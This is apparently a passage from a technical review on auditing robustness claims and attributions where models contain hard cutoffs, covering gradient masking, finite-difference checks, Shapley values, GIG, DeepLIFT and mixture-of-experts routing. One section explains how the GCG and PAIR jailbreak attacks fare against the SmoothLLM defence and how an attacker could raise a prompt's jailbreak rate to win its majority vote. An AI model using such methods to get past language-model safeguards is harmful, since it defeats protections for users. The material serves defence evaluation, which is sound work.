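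Researchers now use the 2018 signs as a routine checklist, sometimes too loosely. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents such checks for a new defence, relying partly on the defended model's steady lead over its baseline as attacks grew stronger. A steady lead is not one of the five signs, and a badly aimed attack could also produce one. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, argues against obfuscation partly because transfer attacks did worse than attacks with full access. It leaves attacks that query the detector, a more demanding test, for future work. Its more useful evidence is that the gradient attack's effect kept growing with more steps, which would be unlikely if the gradients carried no information.

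*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) includes querying attacks. The defence rounds a malware detector's inputs to fewer bits, which adds hard thresholds. A score-based attack succeeded 24.3% of the time, after an average of 2,847 queries, and a decision-based attack succeeded 18.7% of the time, after an average of 1,923. The paper interprets the similarity between these results and the results of its gradient-based attacks as a sign of genuine robustness, but it could equally mean that both kinds of attack were weak. A plot of success against the number of queries would help, because a curve still rising at the end shows that the attack stopped too early.

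Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any automated tool could settle such questions. AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks, covered four of the thirteen defences they tested and only partially broke two that they had broken completely. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, still found no single procedure that covers deterministic, random, multimodal and agent systems. The review also shows old mistakes recurring in new designs. It reports that Kassis and colleagues studied defences that clean an image with a diffusion model before classifying it, and found that the usual software returned incorrect gradients through the cleaning step.

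### The claim that a defence without gradients cannot be attacked

Some developers offer the missing gradient as a reason for confidence. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) proposed a defence against jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce content it should refuse. The defence makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A judge marks each answer as a jailbreak or not, and the defence returns one of the answers that received the majority verdict.

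The GCG attack appends a string of gibberish to a harmful request and uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace. According to a proposition in the paper, SmoothLLM is non-differentiable and "therefore it cannot be adaptively attacked by GCG". Robey (2024) repeats the argument in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*.

SmoothLLM is non-differentiable, since it contains random sampling and a majority vote. This stops an attacker from differentiating the whole defence, but GCG does not differentiate the whole system even when there is no defence, because the judge is already non-differentiable, as Robey and colleagues explain in the same appendix. GCG instead maximises a smooth substitute, the probability that the answer begins with a chosen phrase of agreement. A missing gradient does not by itself prevent the attack, since GCG succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna,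 an open model, with no defence.

The random copies also give an attacker something gradual to work on. Let $p$ be the probability that a single altered copy still jailbreaks the model. With ten copies, the jailbreak wins the vote if at least six succeed, so its chance is

$$P = \sum_{t=6}^{10}\binom{10}{t}\,p^t(1-p)^{10-t}.$$

This is about 5% for $p = 0.3$, 38% for $p = 0.5$ and 85% for $p = 0.7$. An attacker can estimate $p$ for each candidate prompt by running altered copies of it, and keep whichever prompt raises $p$. The attacker needs many runs to do this, but doesn't need a gradient through the vote.

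In addition to the proposition, Robey and colleagues ran an experiment. They built a differentiable version of SmoothLLM that changes tokens instead of characters, ran GCG on it, and tried the resulting prompts on the real defence. These prompts worked no better than ones made for an undefended model. This is useful evidence that the defence resists one adaptive attack, but it doesn't show that the defence would resist attacks that use a better substitute or search without gradients.

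SmoothLLM cut the success rate of ordinary GCG to below 1%. A simpler explanation than the missing gradient is that GCG's strings are fragile, since replacing 10% of their characters at random was enough to cut the rate that far. PAIR, an attack in which another language model writes and revises readable prompts, uses no gradients and depends less on exact characters. SmoothLLM only halved its success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. An auditor who finds that a defence is non-differentiable should therefore change the attack and test prompts that survive small changes of wording.

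### Finite differences at several step sizes

The checks so far judge a gradient by the success of a whole attack. A finite-difference check tests the gradient itself, by comparing it with what happens when an input moves by an ordinary amount $h$. For the first input of a function $F$, lowering the input by $h$ gives the quotient

$$Q(h) = \frac{F(x_1, x_2) - F(x_1 - h,\, x_2)}{h}.$$

If $F$ is smooth, $Q(h)$ converges to the derivative as $h$ shrinks. At the point (0.65, 0.3125), the toy filter's score is 0.515 and the filter blocks the request. The software computes a derivative with respect to $x_1$ of 0.6 for the score and 0 for the decision.

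| $h$ | Score after the step | Result | $Q$ for the score | $Q$ for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.455 | allowed | 0.6 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.485 | allowed | 0.6 | 20 |
| 0.03 | 0.497 | allowed | 0.6 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 0.509 | blocked | 0.6 | 0 |

The quotient for the score agrees with the gradient at every step size. The quotient for the decision grows as the step shrinks, then drops to zero. As long as the step crosses the cutoff, the output jumps by exactly 1, so the quotient equals $1/h$. Once the step is too short to reach the cutoff, the output doesn't change. The cutoff must therefore lie between 0.01 and 0.03 below the starting value (the true distance is 0.025). The auditor can narrow this range by repeatedly testing the midpoint, which takes one query each time.

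An auditor who tried only $h = 0.01$ would get a quotient of zero, which agrees with the useless gradient. The check needs several step sizes, and the largest should match the largest change that matters for the audit. The check also can't distinguish a true jump from a ramp narrower than the smallest step, but this doesn't matter for most audits because the gradient poorly predicts the effect of larger changes in either case.

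At a kink, the quotients settle at different values depending on the direction of the step. For ReLU at zero, they settle at 0 for steps below zero and 1 for steps above. A centred difference, which steps both ways and averages the results, gives 0.5.

When an output is finely rounded, larger steps are more reliable because they average over many small jumps, which is the reverse of the pattern for a single jump. Suppose the toy filter rounds its score to three decimals, which makes the software's gradient zero. At (1, 0.5), steps of 0.1 and 0.01 both give the correct quotient of 0.6, a step of 0.001 gives 1, and a step of 0.0005 gives 0. Low-precision arithmetic has the same effect, so an auditor should not automatically trust the smallest step.

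Stepping along each input takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of them, so researchers usually test random directions instead. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, compares gradients with centred differences along ten random directions per image, using steps of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. Most mismatches are between 0.001 and 0.01, and the median gradient length is 1.67. The paper concludes that the defence does not mask its gradients.

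Such a test can miss a lot. For an image with 150,000 values, a common size, a gradient of length 1.67 typically has a slope of only about 0.004 along a random direction. A mismatch of 0.004 would then be as large as the slope itself, so auditors should report the mismatch as a share of the slope. The steps are also short. The largest covers 0.01, while a budget of 0.031 per value lets an attacker move the whole image a total distance of about 12. The test would miss a threshold just beyond its largest step. Adding directions from a real attack, with steps as long as the attack's, makes the test much more relevant.

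### A reliability score for attribution patching

Attribution patching has its own check. As the first section explained, it estimates the effect of changing an internal value $a$ by $\delta$ as $\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$. Zhang and Wang judge this estimate by the curvature of the output measure $M$, using the Hessian $H$, which is the table of all second derivatives of $M$ at $a$. Their reliability score and corrected estimate are

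$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}, \qquad \hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \hat\Delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta.$$

The score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the estimate. A score near 0 means curvature hardly matters, while a score near 1 means it could cancel or double the estimate. The software computes $H\delta$ directly by differentiating $\nabla M\cdot\delta$ once more, so it never builds the whole Hessian. On Pythia-410M, a small open language model, the extra differentiation raised the total time for all components from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds per prompt.

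For example, when GPT-2 had to complete a sentence with the right person's name, real patches gave one attention head an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Dividing that increase of 0.230 by the original estimate gives a reliability score of 1.32, well above the 0.3 that Zhang and Wang suggest as a warning level.

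The score is useful but imprecise as a general alarm. On Pythia-410M, a warning level of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flags were right. The correction reduced typical errors for attention heads by 72% to 90% across several models, but it can overshoot when a patch is large. For Pythia-410M on the name task, it raised the error on the five most important components from 22% to 47%. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each one brought the error down to 18%.

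All of this assumes that $M$ is smooth along the whole patch. Suppose a JumpReLU unit has a threshold of 0.5. Replacing an input of 0.8 with 0.45 changes the output from 0.8 to 0, a true effect of −0.8. The slope at 0.8 is 1, so the estimate is −0.35. The curvature is zero, so the correction adds nothing and $\tilde R$ is 0, the best possible score. Splitting the change into five steps still gives −0.35, and with very many steps the estimate approaches −0.30, which is even further from the true effect.

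For the toy filter's decision, the estimate and the correction are both zero, which leaves $\tilde R$ undefined. Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite here, so their procedure flags the component for correction. The flag helps only if the auditor responds with a real patch.

Zhang and Wang tested their correction on features from sparse autoencoders with JumpReLU activations, and errors fell by 81% to 86%. This doesn't contradict the example, because the test changes a feature's value after the autoencoder has applied its threshold, and the rest of GPT-2 is smooth. The location of the threshold relative to the patch matters more than whether the system contains one. In mixture-of-experts models, a patch's effect can pass through later top-k selections.

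Running some real patches avoids the smoothness assumption. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use part of a fixed budget to patch a sample of components whose estimates range from low to high. They add the median error in the sample to every estimate they did not check. They use the rest of the budget to patch the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, with 256 real patches per layer, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same running time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

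The method can still miss a rare threshold. A median ignores a few extreme errors, and a component behind a cutoff may have an estimate of zero, which ranks it last for real patching. Each layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons of the kind tested, so a neuron with a zero estimate has less than a 2% chance of being among the 256. If the same task supplies many prompts, Zhang and colleagues can instead learn each component's typical error from earlier prompts. For factual completion, this reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79%. It could also reveal a threshold that the prompts cross regularly, provided the earlier measurements included the component behind it.

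A random sample of real patches is a good addition to any of these methods. If 300 randomly chosen components show no serious error, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all components have one. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, up to 143 could still have serious errors, and a single one of those could be the cutoff that determines the decision.

### What each check can rule out

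One successful attack disproves a claim of robustness, but no number of failed attacks can prove it. Checks on gradients are similarly better at detecting a bad gradient than at confirming that a gradient is good.

| Check | What a bad result establishes | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the budget, then remove it | The search is failing for its own reasons | The search may still miss the nearest failures |
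| Add steps and restarts | The search had stopped too early | It may be stuck on a plateau, where more steps change nothing |
| Compare with an attack that queries the target | The gradient attack is missing failures | Both attacks may be weak |
| Compare with a transfer attack | The gradient attack is missing failures | Very little, since transfer attacks often fail anyway |
| Sample at random within the budget | Failures exist that the search missed | Failures may be too rare to sample, especially with many inputs |
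| Finite differences at several step sizes | The gradient does not describe changes of that size | Thresholds may lie in other directions or beyond the largest step |
| Reliability score | Curvature makes the patching estimate doubtful | Any jump, and some errors in smooth models |
| Real patches on a random sample | The estimates are wrong for those components | A few important components may lie outside the sample |

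## Explaining a decision that crossed a cutoff

When the toy filter blocks the request (1, 0.5), somebody may ask which input was responsible. They could be asking what raised the score from 0 to 0.8, or what changed the decision from allow to block. The answers can differ, because an input can raise the score without changing the decision.

Five calculations, all comparing the request with the baseline (0, 0), give four different answers:

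| Calculation | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on the score | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients on the decision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients on ever steeper sigmoids | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Removing one input at a time | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first row correctly explains the score. In the second row, integrated gradients fails because it leaves out the jump. For the third row, the auditor replaces the decision with a sigmoid, $1/(1 + e^{-\beta(s - 0.5)})$, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and gets steeper as $\beta$ grows. The credits are 0.71 and 0.24 with $\beta = 10$, and they settle at 0.75 and 0.25 by $\beta = 100$, so $x_1$ was supplying three-quarters of the score's rise when the score crossed the cutoff.

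The last two rows compare whole requests. $x_1$ alone gives a score of 0.6, which is enough to block the request, while $x_2$ alone gives only 0.2. A user who wants to get the request through needs this comparison, because setting $x_2$ to 0 would still leave it blocked. The values 0.75 and 0.25 are more useful to a developer who wants to know what raised the score.

Lenders also have to choose which output to explain. Merrill and colleagues developed their method for American lenders, who must explain each decision made using a model. Lenders often approve a fixed share of applicants, so an applicant's rank matters more than the raw score. When Merrill and colleagues converted a neural network's scores to ranks in a test on forest-cover data, one input moved from ninth to fifth place in order of its contribution to the output. An explanation should therefore state which output it attributes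 to the inputs.

### Removal tests and Shapley values

A removal test replaces one input with its baseline value, reruns the system and records the change. Testing $n$ inputs takes $n + 1$ runs, and the test works even if the auditor sees only decisions. However, it can miss the influence of inputs that back each other up. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a network whose output stops rising once either of two inputs is on. When both are on, removing either one changes nothing, so the test attributes none of the output to either input.

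The toy filter behaves the same way if its cutoff is low enough:

| Cutoff | Removal test | Shapley values | Ever steeper sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (either input is enough) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| 0.5 (only $x_1$ is enough) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| 0.7 (both are needed) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) |

The removal credits total 0, 1 or 2, although the decision changes by 1 each time. The sigmoid credits always total 1, but they are the same for all three cutoffs, so they don't show which inputs could have blocked the request on their own.

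Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the output when the inputs in the set $S$ have their real values and all others have baseline values. The credit to input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big),$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs. In words, the auditor switches the inputs from baseline to real values one at a time, notes how much the output changes when input $i$ switches, and averages this over every possible order. The toy filter has two orders. In both of them the decision flips when $x_1$ switches, so $x_1$ gets all the credit.

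The credits always add up to the change in output, but the computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ sets to try, which is about a million for 20 inputs and a billion for 30. The problem is still hard for a linear score with a cutoff, which game theorists call a weighted voting game. In such a game, players hold different numbers of votes and a motion passes once the total reaches a quota. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, point out that computing Shapley values for these games is #P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest counting problems. Exact methods are still practical if the weights are whole numbers of moderate size.

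Otherwise the auditor can sample random orders of the inputs, each of which takes about $n$ runs. If every input can only push the filter towards blocking, each sampled contribution is 0 or 1, and 1,000 orders give a standard error of at most 0.016. For 100 inputs, this takes about 100,000 runs.

### Choosing what replaces an absent input

All these credits depend on the baseline. Suppose the auditor starts from (0.6, 0) instead of (0, 0). The filter allows this request too, with a score of 0.36. But now either input alone is enough to reach the cutoff, so the removal test gives (0, 0) and Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5). The steep sigmoids give about (0.55, 0.45).

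A single baseline is also only one way to fill in an absent input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists two others. The auditor can draw the absent inputs at random from all the real data, or only from cases that match the inputs that are present. If both inputs of the toy filter are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, both methods give credits of 0.5 and 0. The total is 0.5 because the filter blocks half of all such requests, and the credits explain only the difference from that average.

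Drawing from matching cases can give credit to an input that the filter never reads. For example, a filter might block when $x_1$ is at least 0.625 and ignore $x_2$, with $x_1$ evenly spread between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ always half of $x_1$. For the request (1, 0.5), knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$ and therefore the decision, so each input gets a credit of 0.3125. Sundararajan and Najmi object to such results in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019). People often justify using Shapley values on the grounds that no other method satisfies a certain set of axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this uniqueness means little when versions of the method disagree so much, and they propose using a single explicit baseline.

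Averages can also mislead by giving no credit to the input that determined the output. Létoffé and colleagues describe a small decision tree with two yes-or-no inputs. If $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1. If $x_1 = 0$, the output is 1.5 when $x_2 = 1$ and −0.5 when $x_2 = 0$. When both inputs are 1, $x_1$ alone determines the output. Yet SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley values, calculates its scores from expected outputs and gives 0 to $x_1$ and 0.25 to $x_2$. The score for $x_1$ is 0 because learning that $x_1 = 1$ raises the expected output by 0.25 if $x_2$ is unknown and lowers it by 0.25 if $x_2$ is already known, and the two effects cancel.

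*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes replacing the model's output with a yes-or-no function that records whether the output has stayed the same. In the example, this gives 0.5 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. For a request that the toy filter blocks, the replacement changes nothing, because the decision $D$ already records whether the filter still blocks. The scores for that request may therefore still mislead, since SHAP scores can also mislead for classifiers with yes-or-no outputs, according to the same paper.

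Létoffé and colleagues also describe explanations that contain no credits. One type is a minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision. If the toy filter's inputs lie between 0 and 1, then $x_1 = 1$ guarantees a score of at least 0.6, so $x_1$ is such a set by itself. This is more precise than a credit of 1, but checking it requires reasoning about every possible value of the other inputs.

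### Generalized Integrated Gradients

Generalized Integrated Gradients, or GIG, keeps the straight path of integrated gradients and adds the missing credit for jumps. Merrill and colleagues designed it for systems that combine decision trees with neural networks. A small example of such a mixture is

$$F = 0.2\,x_1 + 0.8\cdot\mathbf{1}[x_1 \ge 0.5 \text{ and } x_2 \ge 0.2].$$

The path from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5) passes through the points $(t, 0.5t)$, and $F$ rises from 0 to 1 along it. The calculation has four steps:

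1. Find the crossings. The input $x_2$ reaches 0.2 at $t = 0.4$, and $x_1$ reaches 0.5 at $t = 0.5$.
2. Split the function into a continuous part and a stepwise part. Here the continuous part is $0.2\,x_1$. For a more complicated function, the values just before and just after each crossing give the size of the step.
3. Credit each jump to the input whose boundary the path crosses. Nothing changes at $t = 0.4$, because $x_1$ is still too low. At $t = 0.5$ the output jumps by 0.8, and $x_1$ gets that credit.
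4. Apply integrated gradients to the continuous part and add the results. This gives $x_1$ another 0.2, so the final credits are 1 and 0.

If the path crosses several boundaries at the same point, GIG applies the Shapley formula to the function's values in the regions that meet there. If the limit for $x_2$ were 0.25 instead of 0.2, both inputs would reach their limits at $t = 0.5$. GIG would then split the jump equally between them, giving credits of 0.6 and 0.4. With a limit of 0.3, $x_2$ would reach its limit last and GIG would assign it the whole jump, giving credits of 0.2 and 0.8. Small changes in a limit can therefore shift most of the credit. Ordinary Shapley values with a zero baseline give 0.6 and 0.4 in all three cases.

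GIG satisfies eight axioms. Four are familiar from integrated gradients: completeness, linearity, no credit for inputs that the function ignores, and equal credit for inputs with interchangeable roles. Merrill and colleagues add these:

- Swapping two inputs' roles in a function swaps their credits, provided the function is continuous along the path.
- Credit depends only on how the function behaves near the path.
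- An input with the same value at both ends gets no credit.
- Reversing the path reverses the sign of every credit.

They prove that only GIG satisfies all eight for functions that jump only where a single input crosses a fixed value, as in a decision tree. The result also covers smooth functions of a tree's output, such as a neural network that takes tree scores as inputs.

Ordinary Shapley values violate the axiom about staying near the path, since they depend on requests such as (1, 0), which are far from it. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) shows that Shapley values average over $n!$ paths, each of which changes one input at a time. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik prefer the straight line because the other paths are more likely to pass through combinations that the model never saw in training. All three also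 worked on GIG, yet they concede that uniqueness claims in this field usually depend on slight differences between axioms and are irrelevant to most applications. The straight line has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because a request halfway between a blank one and a real one may also be unlike anything in the training data.

GIG takes fairly little computation for trees. Ward and colleagues' algorithm visits each leaf of each tree at most once per path. A point where $k$ boundaries meet has $2^k$ regions around it, but Merrill and colleagues typically found no more than a few such points per thousand crossings. The auditor needs access to the trees' limits and usually averages the credits over many baselines.

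### Slanted boundaries

The uniqueness proof does not cover the toy filter's cutoff. The boundary is the line $0.6\,x_1 + 0.4\,x_2 = 0.5$, which slants across both axes, so crossing it depends on both inputs. Merrill and colleagues suggest replacing a jump with smooth functions that stay constant along lines parallel to the boundary. For the toy filter, these are the steep sigmoids, which give credits of 0.75 and 0.25. They acknowledge that other sequences of smooth functions converge to the same jump but divide the credit differently.

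Decision trees are a simple example. A tree splits on one input at a time, so it can only approximate a slanted line with a staircase. As the steps get finer, the tree disagrees with the toy filter only in a thinner and thinner strip around the line. But the path always crosses the staircase on a face that belongs to one input (or exactly at a corner), so GIG gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) depending on where the steps lie, however fine they are.

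If every step is 0.1 wide in $x_1$ and 0.15 high in $x_2$, and the auditor shifts the staircase along the line at random, the path hits a face belonging to $x_1$ three times out of four. The average is again (0.75, 0.25), which is a reasonable argument for that split, but the axioms don't require taking the average.

The split also depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose the system stores the square of $x_1$ instead of $x_1$, and the rest of the filter compensates so every decision stays the same. The straight path between the stored values now crosses the cutoff at a different point, and the steep sigmoids give a split of about 0.69 and 0.31. Ward and colleagues note that Shapley values do not change when someone rescales an input in this way.

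A method can satisfy completeness without splitting the credit sensibly. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) measures the actual change in output over each small section of the path, then divides it using weights that depend on the squared gradients. For the toy filter's decision, the credits add up to the whole change of 1. But all the gradients are zero, so the weights are equal and each input gets 0.5. If the filter had a third input that it ignored, each input would get a third. The paper's guarantees assume that gradients change gradually, so they don't cover this case.

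### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, avoids the zero gradient by comparing two complete runs of a network, one on the input and one on a reference input. Its Rescale rule replaces the slope of each nonlinear step with the ratio

$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x},$$

the change in the step's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. A backward pass then multiplies these ratios together, much as the chain rule multiplies derivatives.

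In the toy filter, the score changes by 0.8, with 0.6 coming from $x_1$ and 0.2 from $x_2$. The decision changes by 1, so the ratio is 1/0.8, or 1.25. Multiplying each contribution by this ratio gives credits of 0.75 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$. These match the credits from the steep sigmoids but take only two forward runs and one backward pass to compute. The auditor needs access to the network's internal values and has to make standard software use the ratio at the cutoff instead of the usual derivative.

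DeepLIFT takes little computation, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that it can give different credits to two programs that compute the same function. Two filters with hard thresholds illustrate this. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ each equal 1 when a given condition holds and 0 otherwise, and suppose that neither condition holds for the reference and both hold for the request. The first filter blocks when $c_1 + c_2 \ge 2$, and the second blocks when $2c_1 + c_2 \ge 3$. Each filter blocks exactly when both conditions hold, so they always agree. However, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the conditions credits of 1/2 and 1/2 for the first filter and 2/3 and 1/3 for the second.

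A different problem arises when inputs cancel each other out. If a network calculates the smaller of 3 and 2 by subtraction and a ReLU, the Rescale rule gives all the credit to the 2. Shrikumar and colleagues' alternative, RevealCancel, handles positive and negative contributions separately and gives each input 1 unit of credit. But they sometimes prefer the Rescale rule at a threshold. If values below the threshold are only noise, the Rescale rule gives them no credit, while RevealCancel may give them some.

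Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the score that enters a final sigmoid instead of the sigmoid's output. Once the output has levelled off, the inputs' credits must add up to a fixed total, so one input's credit can fall only because another input rises. The toy filter's decision has the same problem. DeepLIFT gives $x_1$ a credit of 1 for the request (1, 0) but only 0.75 for (1, 0.5), although $x_1$ is the same in both. An auditor who wants to compare requests should therefore divide the score among the inputs and report the decision separately.

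### When credits fail to predict the effect of a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that credits from any method that is both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients or SHAP, can be no better than guessing for predicting how the output will change when an input changes. People often make such predictions, assuming that lowering an input with a large positive credit will lower the output, or that an input with zero credit has no effect.

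The theorem concerns a user who must choose between two descriptions of how a model behaves near one input, for example "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". The user sees only the attribution. Specificity is the worst-case chance of being right when the first description is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each. The theorem states that

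$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

so the two can never add up to more than a coin toss provides. It assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the possible models include simple functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary ReLU networks do.

The proof changes the model elsewhere. Suppose a model has one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. In one version, the output rises steadily from 0 to 0.5. In another, it climbs to 0.8, then falls to 0.5 just before the input reaches 1. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.5 in both versions, although raising the input slightly would increase the output in the first and decrease it in the second.

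The theorem doesn't directly cover a set of models that can only answer yes or no, since these models have no sloping pieces. But their credits leave out the same kind of information. If the toy filter's cutoff is 0.79 instead of 0.5, it still blocks (1, 0.5), and the steep sigmoids still give credits of 0.75 and 0.25. Yet lowering $x_1$ by 0.05 gets the request past the filter with the 0.79 cutoff, while the original filter still blocks it.

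Worst cases need not resemble trained models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets. They trained ten networks on each and moved individual features by up to 10% of their range to see what happened. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar gap inside a language model. SHAP identified features behind an inserted sentiment fairly well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but scored only 0.51 to 0.52 when the researchers deleted the sentiment. That study covers one task and one layer of one model.

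Responses to the theorem vary. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, drop completeness because they consider it too restrictive. They decide how to assign credit for functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, then build other functions from these. In one version, an input's credit is the model's average output when that input keeps its value and the others vary evenly. Their theory assumes continuous models, but the average also exists for the toy filter's decision. The credit for $x_1$ is 1 because the filter always blocks when $x_1 = 1$, and the credit for $x_2$ is 0.5 because it blocks half the time when $x_2 = 0.5$. These credits are clear, but they still don't show how far $x_1$ must fall to change the decision.

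*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem is worse than Bilodeau and colleagues suggest, because crediting inputs one at a time fails even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It credits groups of inputs instead, which would suit the toy filter with a cutoff of 0.7, where only the two inputs together can cause a block.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them differently, and no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete. The paper recommends averaging attributions over many models. Averaging helps a scientist learn about the data, but an auditor has to explain the one filter in use, and the average may describe none of the models.

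Bilodeau and colleagues recommend specifying what the user needs to know, then running the model repeatedly to find out. To test whether an output is sensitive to ten given features, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitivity more than 90% of the time without false alarms. Their guarantee assumes a limit on how fast the output can change, and a hard threshold violates that assumption. Random queries can still detect the sensitivity if the decision differs over a reasonable share of the range.

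The toy filter needs far fewer runs because its score rises with both inputs. One query at (1, 0) returns a block, so lowering $x_2$ from 0.5, even to 0, can't get the request through. A binary search on $x_1$ shows that the filter allows the request once $x_1$ falls below 0.5.

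## Predicting the effect of internal changes when experts or features switch

The toy filter has a single cutoff at the end, but a language model can contain dozens of hard selections in a row. If an auditor changes a value in an early layer, later layers may choose different experts. The features that auditors use to read a model's internal values can switch in the same way. A gradient describes how the original experts and features would respond to the change, so its prediction can fail once one of them is no longer active.

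### How a mixture-of-experts layer processes a token

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds an update to that list. In an ordinary model, one large feed-forward network computes part of the update. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that network with $N$ smaller ones, the experts, and works in four steps:

1. A router turns the token's numbers $x$ into a score for each expert.
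2. The router selects the $k$ experts with the highest scores.
3. It turns the scores into weights $g_i$ and gives every unselected expert a weight of zero.
4. Each selected expert computes an output $E_i(x)$, and the layer adds up the weighted outputs:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,E_i(x).$$

Only the second step is a hard threshold.

An expert is a sensible unit for an audit if it does something a person can describe. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used a language model to label hundreds of experts and found that they often perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX typesetting code. Across 12 models and 58 concepts, they found that single neurons inside experts were easier to match to one concept than neurons in ordinary networks. That comparison used the best result from any expert in any layer, so the mixture-of-experts models had more chances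 to do well.

### Frozen and free selection

Suppose an auditor replaces an expert in an early layer, which lowers an internal value $u$ from 1.0 to 0.8. A later layer selects one of two experts and gives it a weight of 1. Expert A has a score of $u$ and an output of $2u$, and expert B has a score of 0.9 and an output of 5.

| | Expert selected | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the replacement | A | 2 | |
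| After it, selection frozen | A | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| After it, selection free | B | 5 | +3 |
| Gradient estimate | | | −0.4 |

With frozen selection, the auditor reruns the model but keeps the originally selected experts in every later layer, though their weights and outputs can still change. With free selection, each router selects experts again. The gradient estimate is exactly right for the frozen run but has the wrong sign for the free one.

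The frozen run measures how the replacement acts through the experts that produced the original answer, while the free run shows how the model actually behaves after the replacement. A developer who wants to remove a faulty expert from a product needs the free run, because the product's router will pick a substitute. The frozen run suits an auditor who wants to know how the chosen experts worked together on one answer. The difference between the two results, 3.4 here, is the effect of switching.

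Interpretability researchers make a similar choice when they use path patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes as extending activation patching to isolate particular pathways through a model. Freezing the selection blocks the pathways that run through later routers' choices. Nguyen argues more generally that an attribution for a language model has no definite meaning until the auditor states the score, the output, the generation process, the inputs that may receive credit, and what is held fixed.

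Software for freezing a selection already exists because developers need it for reinforcement learning. One program generates answers, another computes the gradients for training, and small numerical differences between the two can change which experts are selected. In an example from *Miles v0.1* (2026), a token goes to experts 2 and 7 in the first program and to 2 and 8 in the second. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) proposes recording the first program's selection and replaying it in the second, which still computes its own weights. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes replay as the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for keeping training stable. *Relax* (2026) found that replay reduced the mismatch between the two programs' log-probabilities by about 38% in tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

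An auditor can run into the same mismatch. If the original run and the changed run use different software or a different number format, some experts may switch even if the intervention has no effect, so both runs should use the same program. The records for freezing are small enough for most audits. In the format that *Miles v0.1* describes, each selected expert takes four bytes per token and layer, which is about 1.5 megabytes per 1,000 tokens for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

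### Tracing a fact to one expert

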